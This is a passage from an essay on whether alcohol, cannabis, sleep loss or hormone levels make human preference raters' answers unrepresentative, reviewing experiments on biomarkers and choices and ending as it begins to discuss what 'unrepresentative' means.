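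In the same study, the model scored better when Fairbairn and colleagues added sober moments to the comparison. It correctly classified 89% of the readings at or above 0.08% and 86% of the rest. Including many sober moments raises the score because sober people are easy to distinguish from very drunk ones, but the sensor is no better at the hard cases. Anyone choosing a sensor for an exclusion rule should therefore ask how it performs near the threshold.

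Other wearables do not detect alcohol. Kaczor, Golleru and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Ethanol Intoxication and Impairment Using Wearable Biosensors*, recorded heart rate, skin temperature, skin conductance and movement in 28 people drinking at a police academy. They trained a model to identify impairment from these signals, with an accuracy of up to 80%. This approach is attractive because it estimates impairment directly, without measuring alcohol concentration first. But dancing or a hot room also changes all four signals, and a supervised drinking session is a poor test of whether a model can distinguish those changes from impairment.

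### How closely blood alcohol tracks impairment

BAC is a useful guide to the danger of driving, on average across many drivers. *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes* (Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues, 2025) reports that a BAC of 0.08% multiplies the odds of being involved in a fatal crash by about 13. A government that wants fewer deaths can reasonably set and enforce a limit, even though some drivers above it would have got home safely.

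A blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% does not mark a sudden change in people. Smith, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising intoxication in healthcare*, list driving limits of 0.00% in Brazil, 0.02% in China, 0.03% in Japan, 0.05% in Australia and typically 0.08% in the United States, with stricter rules in some places for learners and professional drivers. They also note that impairment can occur below 0.08%. The biology of alcohol varies far less between countries than these limits do. Legislators have made different decisions about how much risk to accept and how many people to inconvenience, and a developer who uses 0.08% in an exclusion rule adopts one of those decisions.

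An individual's BAC is often only weakly related to their visible impairment. Smith and colleagues reviewed fifty years of research on how well health workers recognise intoxication. Several studies used checklists of signs such as slurred speech and unsteady walking. In a study of 384 emergency patients, checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with BAC. In another study, covering more than 8,000 hospital visits, scores on a five-part test of speech, movement and coordination accounted for between 9% and 17% of the variation in BAC, depending on how often the patients visited.

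An older checklist did far better, with a correlation of about 0.85, but about three quarters of the patients in that study had no alcohol in their blood and most of the others were very drunk. These easy cases again raised the correlation. A study across 12 countries had the same problem. Clinicians' ratings agreed with BAC 86% of the time overall, but only 39% of the time among patients who said they had been drinking in the previous six hours.

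People are not good at estimating their own intoxication either. According to the review, they do reasonably well at BACs between 0.08% and 0.15%, but overestimate their intoxication at lower levels and underestimate it at higher ones. Past a certain point, they stop feeling any drunker even as their BAC rises. Asking raters whether they feel drunk would therefore work worst for the drunkest raters.

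Professionals also make large errors. In a Finnish study from 1977, emergency doctors recognised intoxication in 28% of patients with a BAC between 0.06% and 0.10%, and in 54% of those between 0.11% and 0.15%. In an American trauma unit, clinicians missed nearly a quarter of intoxicated patients and wrongly judged 26% of the sober ones to be intoxicated. They were more likely to misjudge a sober patient who was young, male or dishevelled. More recent work has not found much improvement. In a 2023 study, clinicians misjudged 17% of sober patients, and guessed that some of them had a BAC as high as 0.35%. Seniority and years of experience made no consistent difference.

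All of these studies count a judgement as wrong when it doesn't match BAC. This is fair if the question is how much someone has drunk, but if the question is impairment, some of those judgements may be correct. A doctor who says that a heavy drinker with a BAC of 0.15% seems fine has misjudged the concentration, but may have described the patient's abilities accurately. The low correlations show that observers' judgements match blood tests poorly, but not which of the two better reflects how well the person can think.

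### Tolerance

The main reason for the disagreement is tolerance. People who drink heavily for years adapt in two ways: their bodies remove alcohol faster, which lowers their BAC, and their brains function better at a given BAC. Only the second adaptation weakens the link between concentration and impairment. Smith and colleagues report that more than 20% of patients with alcohol use disorder showed no visible signs of intoxication even above 0.2%, two and a half times the American driving limit.

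Tolerance also depends on what people practise. *Is Behavioral Tolerance Learned?* (Vogel-Sprott, 1997) reviews experiments in which social drinkers became resistant to alcohol's effects on a task when they were rewarded for performing it well. Without a reward for sober behaviour, they did not develop tolerance. Some people improved by mentally rehearsing the task. If this is right, a person could be tolerant at one activity and impaired at another with the same BAC. Someone who often fills in questionnaires after a few drinks, and is paid to do it carefully, might do it quite well at a BAC that still makes them a dangerous driver.

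People who drink more moderately may feel more sober without being more sober. Motoi, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between self-reported intoxication and psychomotor vigilance task performance after alcohol intake*, gave 93 young adults in Japan the same dose of alcohol relative to body weight. The participants rated how drunk they felt from 0 to 100 and took a five-minute reaction test, in which they pressed a key whenever a counter appeared on a screen. The researchers counted a response slower than 355 milliseconds as a lapse.

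People who normally drank more felt less drunk. For each extra point on a short questionnaire about drinking habits, people rated their drunkenness about 4.5 points lower at 40 minutes. But the heavier drinkers did not have significantly fewer lapses, so their lower ratings had no clear basis in their performance. The study excluded people with serious drinking problems, which may explain why it found so little of the real tolerance that doctors see in hospitals.

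Breath alcohol weakly predicted lapses 40 minutes after drinking began, but no longer predicted them at 100 minutes. Everyone received the same dose relative to their weight, so their breath readings did not vary much, which alone would make the relationship look weaker than it is in a bar. People still had more lapses at 100 minutes than before drinking, even though their average breath alcohol had fallen below Japan's driving limit. Boredom or fatigue from repeating the test could explain some of this increase.

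### On the way up and on the way down

Someone who drinks in an evening passes through most blood alcohol levels twice, once as the level rises and again as it falls. In 1919, Edward Mellanby reported from experiments on dogs that a given level caused more impairment on the way up. One explanation is that the brain adapts to alcohol within hours. If this Mellanby effect is real, two breath readings of 0.08% on the same night may correspond to quite different degrees of impairment.

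The evidence in people is mixed. In *The "Mellanby effect" in alcoholised e-scooter drivers*, Zube, Lau and colleagues (2022) analysed 16 people who rode an e-scooter around an obstacle course at similar alcohol levels while those levels were rising and while they were falling. Performance while levels were rising was about 92% of performance while they were falling, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Riders made significantly more errors at only one of nine obstacles, which is not surprising with nine comparisons. They were also significantly slower at three obstacles, perhaps because they noticed their clumsiness and tried to compensate.

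According to Zube and colleagues, *A systematic review of the evidence for acute tolerance to alcohol* (2017) concluded that people feel less drunk and are more willing to drive when their BAC is falling, but the skills they need for driving seem to be worse. So feeling less drunk may be a poor sign of recovery.

Part of the change in how intoxicated people feel has nothing to do with alcohol. In an experiment in *Association of cerebellar and pre-motor cortex gray matter density with subjective intoxication*, people rated their intoxication at about 38 out of 100 while their alcohol level was rising and 30 while it was falling. Their ratings also fell in placebo sessions, from 9 to 5, which is roughly half the drop seen with alcohol.

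*Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function* describes alcohol as mainly stimulating at low doses while BAC rises, and mainly sedating at high doses and while BAC falls. The sedation, measured by how quickly people fall asleep when given the chance, lasts for at least two hours after BAC returns to zero. An exclusion rule based on breath alcohol would accept answers from those two hours as sober. It would also treat a lively person at 0.08% early in the evening the same as a drowsy person at 0.08% after midnight.

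### Cannabis

A blood alcohol reading of zero at least means that the person has not drunk much recently. Blood tests for THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, are a less reliable guide to recent use, because THC dissolves in fat and returns slowly to the blood. Tests can detect it up to 30 days after someone last used it, although the effects of smoking usually last three to five hours.

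Fitzgerald and colleagues asked 190 regular cannabis users to abstain for at least 48 hours and then measured the THC in their blood. Several American states set driving limits of 2 or 5 nanograms of THC per millilitre of blood, and others prohibit any detectable amount.

| Legal limit | Share over the limit after abstaining |
|---|---|
| Any detectable THC (0.5 ng/mL in this study) | 43% |
| 2 ng/mL | 24% |
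| 5 ng/mL | 5.3% |

People above each limit did not drive significantly worse on a simulator than people below it. The highest reading, 16.2 ng/mL, came from a woman who drove slightly better than average. She used cannabis almost daily and said she had abstained for two and a half days.

Participants could have broken their promise to abstain. The researchers checked for this by measuring THC in everyone's blood for about five hours after a smoking session in the laboratory. If someone had secretly smoked that morning, their THC should have continued to fall over the day. In the group that smoked a placebo, it barely changed. The woman with the highest reading rose to 135 ng/mL after smoking real cannabis and then returned to 16.5, almost exactly where she started. This is strong evidence that her normal level was about 16. The driving comparison at the 5 ng/mL limit is weaker because only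 ten people were above it.

THC also seems to be a poor measure of impairment shortly after smoking, when people really are impaired. In *Cannabis and Driving in Older Adults*, drivers weaved more 30 minutes after smoking, but those with more THC in their blood did not weave significantly more than the others. With about 30 drivers, the study could have missed a modest relationship. *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance* mentions an experiment in which heavy and occasional users smoked by the same procedure. THC peaked at 121 ng/mL in the heavy users and 49 ng/mL in the occasional users, so the people with the most THC may also be the most tolerant.

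Some researchers still hope to find a useful threshold. *Cannabis in road traffic* analysed 740 cases of suspected impaired driving to identify the THC level above which impairment increases, and it cites simulator studies in which drivers weaved more as their THC rose. But police had picked out the 740 drivers as possibly impaired, so the sample was unlikely to include regular users who had THC in their blood and drove normally, who are the people a threshold would misclassify.

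The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Congress in 2017 that blood THC levels and impairment do not appear to be closely related. Germany still adopted a limit of 3.5 ng/mL in 2024, on the advice of an expert group. That limit applies to blood serum, where THC readings are higher than in whole blood, so it is in effect closer to the American limit of 2 ng/mL than to the limit of 5 ng/mL. A country may need some limit to prosecute anyone, but a developer who only wants to clean a dataset does not, and would probably learn more by asking when the person last smoked.

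Reports of feeling high can also be misleading. In *Driving by frequent cannabis users 'the morning after'*, frequent users still reported some intoxication the next morning, up to about 30 on a 100-point scale, although their simulated driving was not impaired. The researchers had seen placebos produce similar ratings in earlier studies.

### Sleep

The simplest marker of sleep loss is the number of hours a person has been awake, which is a measure of exposure. Sleep loss has no equivalent of ethanol that a device could measure in the breath.

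The common claim that a night without sleep is like being drunk comes largely from an experiment that Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid published in 1997. Forty people stayed awake for 28 hours in one session, and in another they drank at regular intervals until their BAC reached 0.10%. Every half hour they took a computer test of hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours awake, their average score had fallen as far as it did at a BAC of 0.05%, and after 24 hours it had fallen about as far as at 0.10%.

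The experiment matched scores after sleep loss to scores after drinking on one tracking task. It did not show that tired people resemble drunk people in other respects, or that being tired or drunk changes what people choose. The figures are averages, and people differ greatly in how well they cope without sleep. A person who gets up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours at midnight, so a rule that took the comparison literally and used the Australian driving limit would delete data from the end of many ordinary days.

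Wearable trackers can count hours of sleep automatically. In 2024, Rebecca Robbins and colleagues compared an Oura ring, a Fitbit and an Apple Watch with laboratory sleep recordings in 35 healthy adults, and all three devices correctly identified at least 95% of the time people spent asleep. Trackers generally have more trouble recognising wakefulness, because someone lying still in bed looks much like someone asleep. They may therefore count a bad sleeper's hours awake in bed as sleep. Even a perfect count would not show how much sleep that person needs.

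A blood test for sleep loss is still experimental. Katy Jeppe and colleagues (2024) used five substances in the blood to distinguish young, healthy people who had been awake for 24 to 38 hours from those who had been awake for 16 hours or less. Their model was right about 95% of the time when it accounted for each person's own levels, and 79% when it did not. The second figure is more relevant to a developer who has no earlier samples from a rater. The test was also designed to detect much more severe sleep loss than most raters will have. Someone who slept for five hours last night and has been up since seven would count as well rested in this study.

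A reaction-time test like the one in the Japanese alcohol study measures impairment directly. Sleep researchers use it widely, and according to Motoi and colleagues, even a three-minute version can detect the effects of both alcohol and lack of sleep. A poor score doesn't show which of the two caused it. This could be an advantage for an exclusion rule, since a developer worried about impairment may not care where it came from.

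The test has other limitations. Some people are slow even when sober and rested, so the developer needs a baseline score from each person. People can also make an extra effort to concentrate for three minutes, or do badly on purpose to end a session early. Most importantly, the test measures the ability to stay alert during a dull task. Slower key presses might go with worse judgement about which of two answers is better, but someone would have to test this separately. In the experiment by Castillo and colleagues, the sleepy participants were about as consistent in their choices as the alert ones.

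### Hormones

Everyone always has cortisol and testosterone in their blood, and a person with no cortisol would be dangerously ill. Alcohol differs mainly in that almost everyone's level is close to zero when they have not been drinking. Zero is therefore an obvious baseline for a developer to use for alcohol, even if the choice of 0.08% as a cutoff is partly arbitrary.

Normal levels also change through the day. Cortisol rises before people wake, peaks about half an hour after they do and falls to its lowest point around midnight. A rule that excluded the highest 10% of all cortisol readings as "stressed" would delete 10% of the data whatever condition people were in, and many of the deleted episodes would come from people who had just got up. A developer could set a separate threshold for each hour, but people who work at night have a different rhythm.

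On top of the daily rhythm, the body releases cortisol in pulses, roughly one an hour, so two samples taken half an hour apart can differ considerably even in someone who has been sitting quietly. Exercise and meals can also raise cortisol. After a stressful event, the level usually takes 20 or 30 minutes to peak, so a sample taken when someone answers a question partly reflects events before the session.

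Testosterone has a similar problem. In men in their thirties, it is about a fifth to a quarter lower in the late afternoon than in the early morning, and the difference shrinks with age. Levels also vary more than threefold among healthy young men, so a level that is unusually high for one man may be normal for another. Women's levels are far lower than men's.

Laboratory methods add some variation. Many laboratories detect hormones with antibodies, which can also react to similar molecules. Mass spectrometry, which separates molecules by weight, is more reliable, especially for the low testosterone levels found in women, but it costs more. Most of a hormone in the blood is attached to proteins, and only the small free part can act on cells. Contraceptive pills that contain oestrogen increase the protein that carries cortisol, so a woman who takes them can have a high total cortisol level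 without any increase in free cortisol.

Doctors use thresholds for hormones. American urologists, for example, generally treat a total testosterone below 300 nanograms per decilitre as low, and require two low early-morning results, along with symptoms, to diagnose a deficiency. The threshold helps them decide whom to treat for a long-term condition. Neither it nor any comparable figure identifies the hours when a man is incapable of judging what he wants.

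A developer could instead compare people with themselves, as Lazzaro and colleagues did in their study of the menstrual cycle. Their urine tests detected the hormone surge that precedes ovulation, a definite event that is much easier to recognise than an "abnormal" level of testosterone. The surge shows where a woman is in her cycle, but not that she has lost any ability.

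## What the measured states do to people's choices

Even if a marker always showed when a rater had lost some ability, a developer would still need to know how that loss affects the rater's answers. Slow reactions could go with careless answers, different wishes, or no change in the answers.

### Three kinds of alteration

More random error means a lower β in the noisy-rational model. If alcohol halves Ana's β, an option she picks 95% of the time when sober drops to 81%, and one she picks 70% of the time drops to 60%.

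With a preference shift, the person reliably picks something else, as Ana did in her hundred answers.

A person who loses understanding or attention keeps the same values but misjudges which option serves them. Suppose Ana wants accurate medical advice, drunk or sober. She compares a short, correct answer from a chatbot with a long one that recommends a dangerous dose. She notices the dose and picks the short answer when sober, but misses it and picks the long one when drunk. Her labels reverse as completely as in a preference shift, and a machine trained on the drunk labels learns that she likes long answers.

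A developer would need more than the original labels to tell these apart. Three extra tests would help:

| What happened to Ana | Same question asked twice | Questions with an obviously better option | Someone points out the dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random error | Her answers disagree more often | More mistakes | Her answers are still scattered |
| Preference shift | Her answers agree as often as before | No more mistakes than before | She still picks the long answer |
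| Loss of understanding | Her answers may well agree | More mistakes, mostly on complicated questions | She switches to the short answer |

Real results would be messier, because a state can do all three at once, and Ana might switch only to please whoever corrected her. The last column also relies on the normative assumption that she wanted accurate advice all along. Most people would accept this assumption for medical doses, but agreeing on a similar test for dancing would be harder.

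A reaction-time test does not show whether a person's choices have changed. Someone with slow reactions may give the same answers as usual if they have plenty of time, but will make mistakes if each question has a ten-second limit. A person's preferences could also shift without their reactions slowing.

### Alcohol and the belief that one has drunk

In the bar experiments by Burghart and colleagues, people decided how much to drink. Corazzini, Filippin and Vanin (2015), in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, avoided this self-selection by assigning drinks at random. They invited 39 students in Milan to sessions that might involve alcohol. Twenty got peach juice with enough ethanol to bring them to an alcohol level of about 0.08%, and 19 got peach juice with a little grappa on the rim of the glass for the smell. Everyone first sucked a strong lozenge to make the difference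 harder to taste. Another 38 students did the same tasks in sessions where nobody mentioned alcohol.

The students knew that the researchers would pay them for one of their decisions, chosen at random. In one task, they could receive €20 one hour after the session, and said how much extra money they would require to wait several days instead. In others, they could give part of €20 to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières or to LaVoce, an Italian website about economics. They also set selling prices for ten gambles, which showed how much money they would give up to avoid risk.

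| Average | Alcohol | Placebo | No mention of alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured BAC | 0.060% | 0.002% | Not measured |
| BAC they guessed | 0.072% | 0.037% | Not asked |
| Extra payment to wait 7 days | €11.13 | €7.84 | €8.39 |
| Extra payment to wait 8 days | €13.10 | €9.74 | €9.62 |
| Gift to the medical charity | €4.65 | €7.18 | €9.50 |
| Gift to the website | €2.80 | €2.40 | €4.98 |
| Given up to avoid risk | €1.64 | €0.59 | €1.54 |

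People may behave differently after drinking because of the ethanol, or because they think they are drunk and expect drunk people to behave in a certain way. A placebo group has the belief without the ethanol. If the placebo and alcohol groups believe they are equally drunk, any difference between them comes from the ethanol. In Corazzini and colleagues' study, the placebo group thought they were about half as drunk as the alcohol group did, so the researchers used each person's guess of their own BAC to estimate the effect of measured BAC separately from the effect of overestimating it.

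By this method, alcohol itself made people more impatient, and overestimating one's BAC had no clear effect. However, the evidence on impatience is fairly weak. A simple comparison of the alcohol and placebo groups gives a p-value of 0.098 for the seven-day wait, and the researchers say the true effect may be small. Alcohol also seemed to reduce gifts to the medical charity, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. Alcohol had no significant effect on risk-taking overall.

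The students who heard nothing about alcohol were more generous than the placebo group, but the placebo group's belief that they had drunk alcohol may not be the reason. The students who heard nothing about alcohol had answered a different invitation and were not randomly assigned to their group. Women also made up 58% of that group, compared with 26% of the placebo group, and women gave more in this experiment.

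*Pharmacological and Expectancy Effects of a Low Amount of Alcohol Drinking* reports that expecting alcohol influenced risky choices more than a small dose of alcohol did. The dose should have produced a BAC of about 0.02%, although the researchers did not measure it during the experiment. If this finding is right, people who wrongly believe they have drunk alcohol could make different choices, and an exclusion rule based on breath tests would keep their data because they would test at zero.

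It is also unclear whether the students in Milan became impatient because they cared less about money they would receive next week, which would be a preference shift, or because they had trouble picturing next week, which would be a loss of ability. *Deficits in episodic future thinking following acute alcohol consumption*, a double-blind experiment with 124 social drinkers, found that alcohol made people worse at imagining future events. A researcher could help drunk participants picture what they would do with the money and see whether they then asked for less money in return for waiting. If they did, at least part of the impatience would be due to a loss of ability.

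Corazzini and colleagues argue that alcohol did not make choices noisier, because the amounts people would pay for a small electronic game varied less in the alcohol group than in the others. This is weak evidence, since variation between people does not show whether each person would give the same answer twice, and choices in the gambles varied more in the alcohol group than in the placebo group.

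### Giving and cooperation

*The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making* (Bregu, Deck and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar experiment in Arkansas and concludes that alcohol makes people more generous. The researchers randomly gave 41 people vodka with tonic water and 41 people tonic water with only a trace of vodka. Each person then made 59 choices. Some were in dictator games, in which one person decides how to split money with another who has no say. Others were in games in which two people do well if both cooperate, but each takes a risk by cooperating.

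The alcohol group gave away an average of $8.10, compared with $6.37 in the control group, and cooperated 58% of the time, compared with 52%. Both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22 and p = 0.16). The conclusion that alcohol increases generosity comes from a second analysis, which used people's measured BAC instead of their group. There, a BAC 0.08 percentage points higher was associated with giving $2.77 more, a result significant only at the 10% level.

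This second analysis loses some of the benefit of random assignment. BACs in the alcohol group ranged from 0.036% to 0.124% when people began the tasks, partly because some had not finished their drinks and others had probably eaten beforehand. People who finish a large vodka and tonic because an experimenter asked them to may also be more cooperative in games.

With ten seconds per problem, the alcohol group did about as well at arithmetic as the control group. They got 87% of the additions right, compared with the control group's 89%, and 50% of the multiplications, compared with 49%. They were also slightly better at estimating the number of letters in a grid, which puzzled Bregu and colleagues, who thought it might be a fluke. An experiment with this many tasks will produce some flukes, and the findings about generosity could be among them.

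Bregu and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those in Milan because their participants gave money to someone else in the experiment, while the Italian students gave to organisations. Drinkers might feel closer to people in the same room. A later experiment makes this explanation less convincing. In *Alcohol unleashes homo economicus by inhibiting cooperation*, Zak, Hayes and colleagues (2021) put 128 people into groups of four after they had drunk either alcohol or a placebo. Each person had $10 and could put any amount into a common pool, which the researchers tripled and divided equally. Each dollar contributed returned 75 cents to every member of the group, including the contributor.

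People who had drunk alcohol contributed $3.61 on average, and the placebo group contributed $5.32 (p = 0.005). Nineteen people in the alcohol group contributed nothing, compared with nine in the placebo group. As in Arkansas, the beneficiaries were other people in the same session, but here alcohol made people less cooperative. The average BAC was only 0.05%, so many of these participants would also have been below an exclusion threshold of 0.08%.

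This is the strongest of the three results on generosity because it comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups. It doesn't establish that drunk people are generally selfish, because the games differ in whether a gift is a pure sacrifice, whether the giver hopes for something back, and who receives it. A developer who knows only that a rater's BAC is 0.08% can't predict whether the rater's answers about sharing will be more or less generous than usual.

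Alcohol can also affect how people treat others by making it harder to understand what others feel. In *A moderate dose of alcohol selectively reduces empathic accuracy*, alcohol made people less accurate at some judgements of the emotions of others they watched on video. A drunk rater might care just as much about comforting a grieving user but be worse at judging which of two messages would do it.

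### The drunk utilitarian

Moral dilemmas seem closer to what people usually mean by values. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch dilemma, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge to his death. Researchers call choosing to sacrifice one person utilitarian because it saves the most lives.

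In 2015, Aaron Duke and Laurent Bègue reported that drinkers in French bars were more willing to push the man if their BAC was higher. The correlation was 0.29 among 61 people and 0.32 in a second study of 42. The correlation between BAC and willingness to use the switch was weaker and not significant. The finding about pushing was surprising because a leading theory holds that people need self-control to overcome their horror at pushing someone. Alcohol is supposed to weaken self-control, so drunk people should push less often if the theory is right.

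Two later experiments gave participants alcohol instead of studying people who had chosen to drink. Karina Arutyunova and colleagues tested 40 people both drunk and sober. Francis and colleagues (2019), in *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, gave 48 students a placebo, a low dose or a higher dose. Neither experiment found a significant effect on moral judgements, but the samples were small and the doses fairly low.

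Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and colleagues (2021), in *The Drunk Utilitarian Revisited*, ran a larger test with 329 people and more alcohol, and registered their predictions in advance. They also tried to find out why someone might push the man. The person might care more about saving lives, care less about the rule against killing, or be more willing to act, whatever the action. The usual dilemmas cannot separate these explanations, because the utilitarian answer always involves both acting and breaking a rule.

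The researchers therefore used 12 basic dilemmas in four versions each, varying whether the action does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. People who mainly care about consequences will change their answer when the benefits change, people who mainly care about rules will change it when the rule changes, and people who just like to act will say yes more often in all four versions. The CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction, turns the pattern of answers into a score for each tendency. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, weaker concern for rules or greater readiness to act would explain the results from the bars more plausibly than greater concern for the five workers.

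Alcohol had no significant effect on any of the three scores or on answers to the trolley problems. The p-value for the trolley problems was 0.065, so the experiment does not rule out a small effect. Two thirds of the people who received the placebo correctly guessed that they had drunk no alcohol, which makes the experiment a weak test of how believing one has drunk alcohol affects choices.

The researchers suggest that the correlation in the bars may come from differences between people. Those who drink a lot in an evening may worry less about harm to themselves and others, drunk or sober. If so, excluding everyone over 0.08% would remove the opinions of people who are more willing to push the man even when sober, rather than a distortion caused by alcohol.

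However, Karlsson, Persson and colleagues (2021), in *Acute effects of alcohol on social and personal decision making*, found a shift towards utilitarian judgements. Their trial, which also had a registered plan, gave 264 people either a placebo or 0.6 g of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and Sorokowski (2023), in *Alcohol and morality*, later reported that a single drink made people more willing to say that they would harm others or behave impurely. One large trial has therefore found the "drunk utilitarian" effect and another has not. If there is an effect, it probably depends on the exact questions and is not very large.

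### Short sleep

Dickinson and McElroy (2016), in *Sleep Restriction and Time-of-Day Impacts On Simple Social Interaction*, studied the kind of tiredness many people have at work. They recruited 184 young adults, including 30 who slept normally throughout as a comparison. The others spent five or six hours a night in bed for one week and eight or nine for another, in random order, with a week of normal sleep in between. They slept at home and wore wrist monitors.

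After each of the two weeks, participants played games for real money. In the trust game, one player can send some of $10 to another, the researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants who were more sleep-deprived sent less as the first player and returned less as the second. They also kept more for themselves in the dictator game.

Sending money in the trust game is a gamble, so sleepy people might send less because they dislike risk. To check this, the researchers also had people play a version in which they knew a computer program would decide how much to return. Lack of sleep had no significant effect on how much they sent to the program, which suggests that tired people became warier of other people and not of risk in general.

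The main analysis used the gap between how much each person slept and how much they said they needed, rather than simply comparing the short week with the long one. The experiment randomised how much people slept but not their stated need. People who say they need nine hours may differ from people who say they need seven in other ways, including how much they trust strangers.

How sleep loss affects risk-taking depends on the person's sex and on whether the choice involves gains or losses. Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2022), in *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction*, tested 47 healthy adults after a week of good sleep and again after either 24 hours awake or four nights with four hours in bed. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble, to win money in one set of choices and to avoid losing it in the other.

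- When they could win money, women chose the safer gamble more often after both kinds of sleep loss. Men did not change.
- When they could lose money, men chose the riskier gamble more often after 24 hours awake, but not after four short nights. Women did not change significantly.

A night without sleep multiplied the women's odds of choosing the safer gamble by about 1.8 when they could win money. A woman who chose it 60% of the time when rested would choose it 73% of the time after the sleepless night. When the men could lose money, their odds of choosing safely fell to 0.39 of their rested level, so a man who chose the safer gamble half the time would choose it 28% of the time. These shifts are large, but the estimates are imprecise because only 10 men and 13 women completed the night without sleep. The range for the women runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the odds. The tired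 participants also took the test about two hours earlier in the morning than the rested ones.

Earlier studies disagree with this one and with each other. Using a similar task, Benjamin McKenna and colleagues found the opposite pattern: a night awake made people less cautious about gains and less reckless about losses. Tina Sundelin and colleagues found that two nights of short sleep had no effect. Lim and colleagues suggest that small differences in the gambles may explain the conflict with McKenna's results, since the safer gamble in their own task always paid something. If changing the payoffs can reverse the effect of a sleepless night, knowing how long a rater has been awake will not help a developer much in predicting how the rater's answers to new questions have changed.

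McElroy and Dickinson's *Winning and Losing* gives a better idea of how much ordinary short sleep affects choices. In a three-week experiment of the same design, 149 people slept an average of 5.6 hours a night in the short week and 7.2 in the long one. They took slightly more risk after the short week, scoring 4.69 compared with 4.50. Sleep explained about a thousandth of the variation in their choices.

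The wording of the question and repetition of the task both had larger effects. People took the gamble 52% of the time when the question described the safe option as a loss, and 38% when it described the same kind of option as a gain. In a group of 30 people who slept well throughout, the risk score fell from 5.15 to 4.69 just because they were doing the task for the second time, which was more than twice the change caused by a week of short sleep.

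The experiment also included questions with one obviously better option. People chose it more than 95% of the time, whether or not they were short of sleep. This suggests that they were still paying attention and understood the choices, so the small change in risk-taking looks more like a shift in preferences than a loss of understanding. An exclusion rule based on an attention test would have kept the answers people gave when short of sleep.

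People took more risk if they were short of sleep or if the session was at a bad time of day for them, but not if both were true. In this case, a developer would have been wrong to assume that people with two warning signs gave the most altered answers.

### Testosterone and cortisol

Interest in hormones and financial risk grew after 2008, when John Coates and Joe Herbert published a study of 17 male traders on a London trading floor. Over eight working days, the traders made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high. Their cortisol rose when their results and the market became more volatile. The study could not show that testosterone caused the profits.

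Other early studies compared people's natural hormone levels with their choices. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) review the results in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*. One study found that men with more testosterone took more risk. Another found this link in women but not men, and a third found it in men but not women. A fourth found that people with middling levels took the least risk.

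Experiments that gave people testosterone were no more consistent. In one, men became less generous in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In another, women became more generous. The studies that reported a significant effect had samples of 24 to 118 people. Small studies often produce false positives, and researchers can make this worse by trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result.

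Dreber and colleagues then ran a much larger trial, giving 1,000 men either a testosterone nasal gel or a placebo. Earlier work had shown that the testosterone dose raises levels in the blood by 60% to 80%. Half an hour later, the men made decisions about risk, fairness, trust, charity and competition. The researchers tested nine hypotheses they had registered before looking at the data, and found no significant effect for any of them.

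The estimates are precise enough to rule out large average effects. Men who received testosterone gave 4 cents less out of $10 in the dictator game, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 30 cents less to 22 cents more. They were 1.9 percentage points more likely to choose a competitive payment scheme, and the interval runs from 4 points less likely to 8 points more likely.

This is much better evidence than the earlier experiments, including *A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration*, which found that testosterone made young men take more risk when the options were framed positively and less when they were framed negatively. The trial tested a single dose in men, so it does not show what years of high or low testosterone do, or what happens in women. (A 2009 trial by Niklas Zethraeus and colleagues gave 200 postmenopausal women testosterone, oestrogen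 or a placebo for four weeks and also found no effect on such choices.) But a developer who discards data when a saliva sample shows high testosterone is assuming that short-term changes affect choices, and the single-dose trial tested that kind of change.

The case for cortisol is somewhat stronger. In 2014, Narayanan Kandasamy, Coates and colleagues gave volunteers hydrocortisone for eight days, which raised their cortisol by about 69%, roughly the increase the researchers had seen in traders when markets became volatile. The first dose did not clearly change how much risk the volunteers took, but by the eighth day they had become more cautious. The experiment was small and needs a test on the scale of the testosterone trial. If the result holds, one high reading would still not be enough, because the same level had different effects on the first day and the eighth.

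### From group averages to one rater

A developer needs to know whether alcohol makes people more or less generous to correct their answers, but not to delete them. However, deletion only helps if the state changed the answers, and for several of the states and choices in these experiments, the average change was too small to detect or close to zero.

An average change of zero can also hide changes in individuals. Suppose lack of sleep makes half of a company's raters 10 percentage points more likely to choose cautious answers and the other half 10 points less likely. The combined labels will look the same with or without the tired episodes, but a machine that learns about each rater separately will get all of them wrong. A trial that reports only the group average would miss this. Some of the sleep studies that did not compare men with women may have missed such a difference.

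A developer could compare each rater's answers in the marked state with the same rater's answers out of it, but small differences take many answers to detect. In the hypothetical example, alcohol changed Ana's rate of choosing A by 40 points, and about 25 answers in each state would usually be enough to detect that. Most of the differences in these experiments were far smaller. Bregu and colleagues, for example, observed a change in cooperation from 52% to 58%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change like that, a developer would need about 1,100 answers from Ana sober and another 1,100 from her drunk, all to the same kind of question.

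## What it could mean for a choice to be unrepresentative

Suppose a developer collected those 2,200 answers and they showed beyond doubt that Ana chooses differently at 0.08%. The developer might then call her drunk answers unrepresentative and delete them. But "unrepresentative" can mean at least four things:

- The choice is unusual for her.
- The choice rests on a misunderstanding.
- She does not endorse the choice on reflection.
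- The choice is bad for her.

These senses often coincide. Someone who gets drunk once a year, misreads a contract, signs it, regrets it and loses money has made a choice that is unrepresentative in every sense. The following three people are harder to classify.

Viktor has several drinks every evening and then rates chatbot answers, so his blood alcohol is above 0.08% for nearly all his labels. Mina is shy. When she is sober, she tells her colleagues that their plans are fine, but after two glasses of wine she tells them what she thinks. Ten years ago, while sober, Paul turned down a job abroad because it seemed risky, and he now regrets it.

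| | Viktor's evening answers | Mina's frank opinions | Paul's sober refusal |
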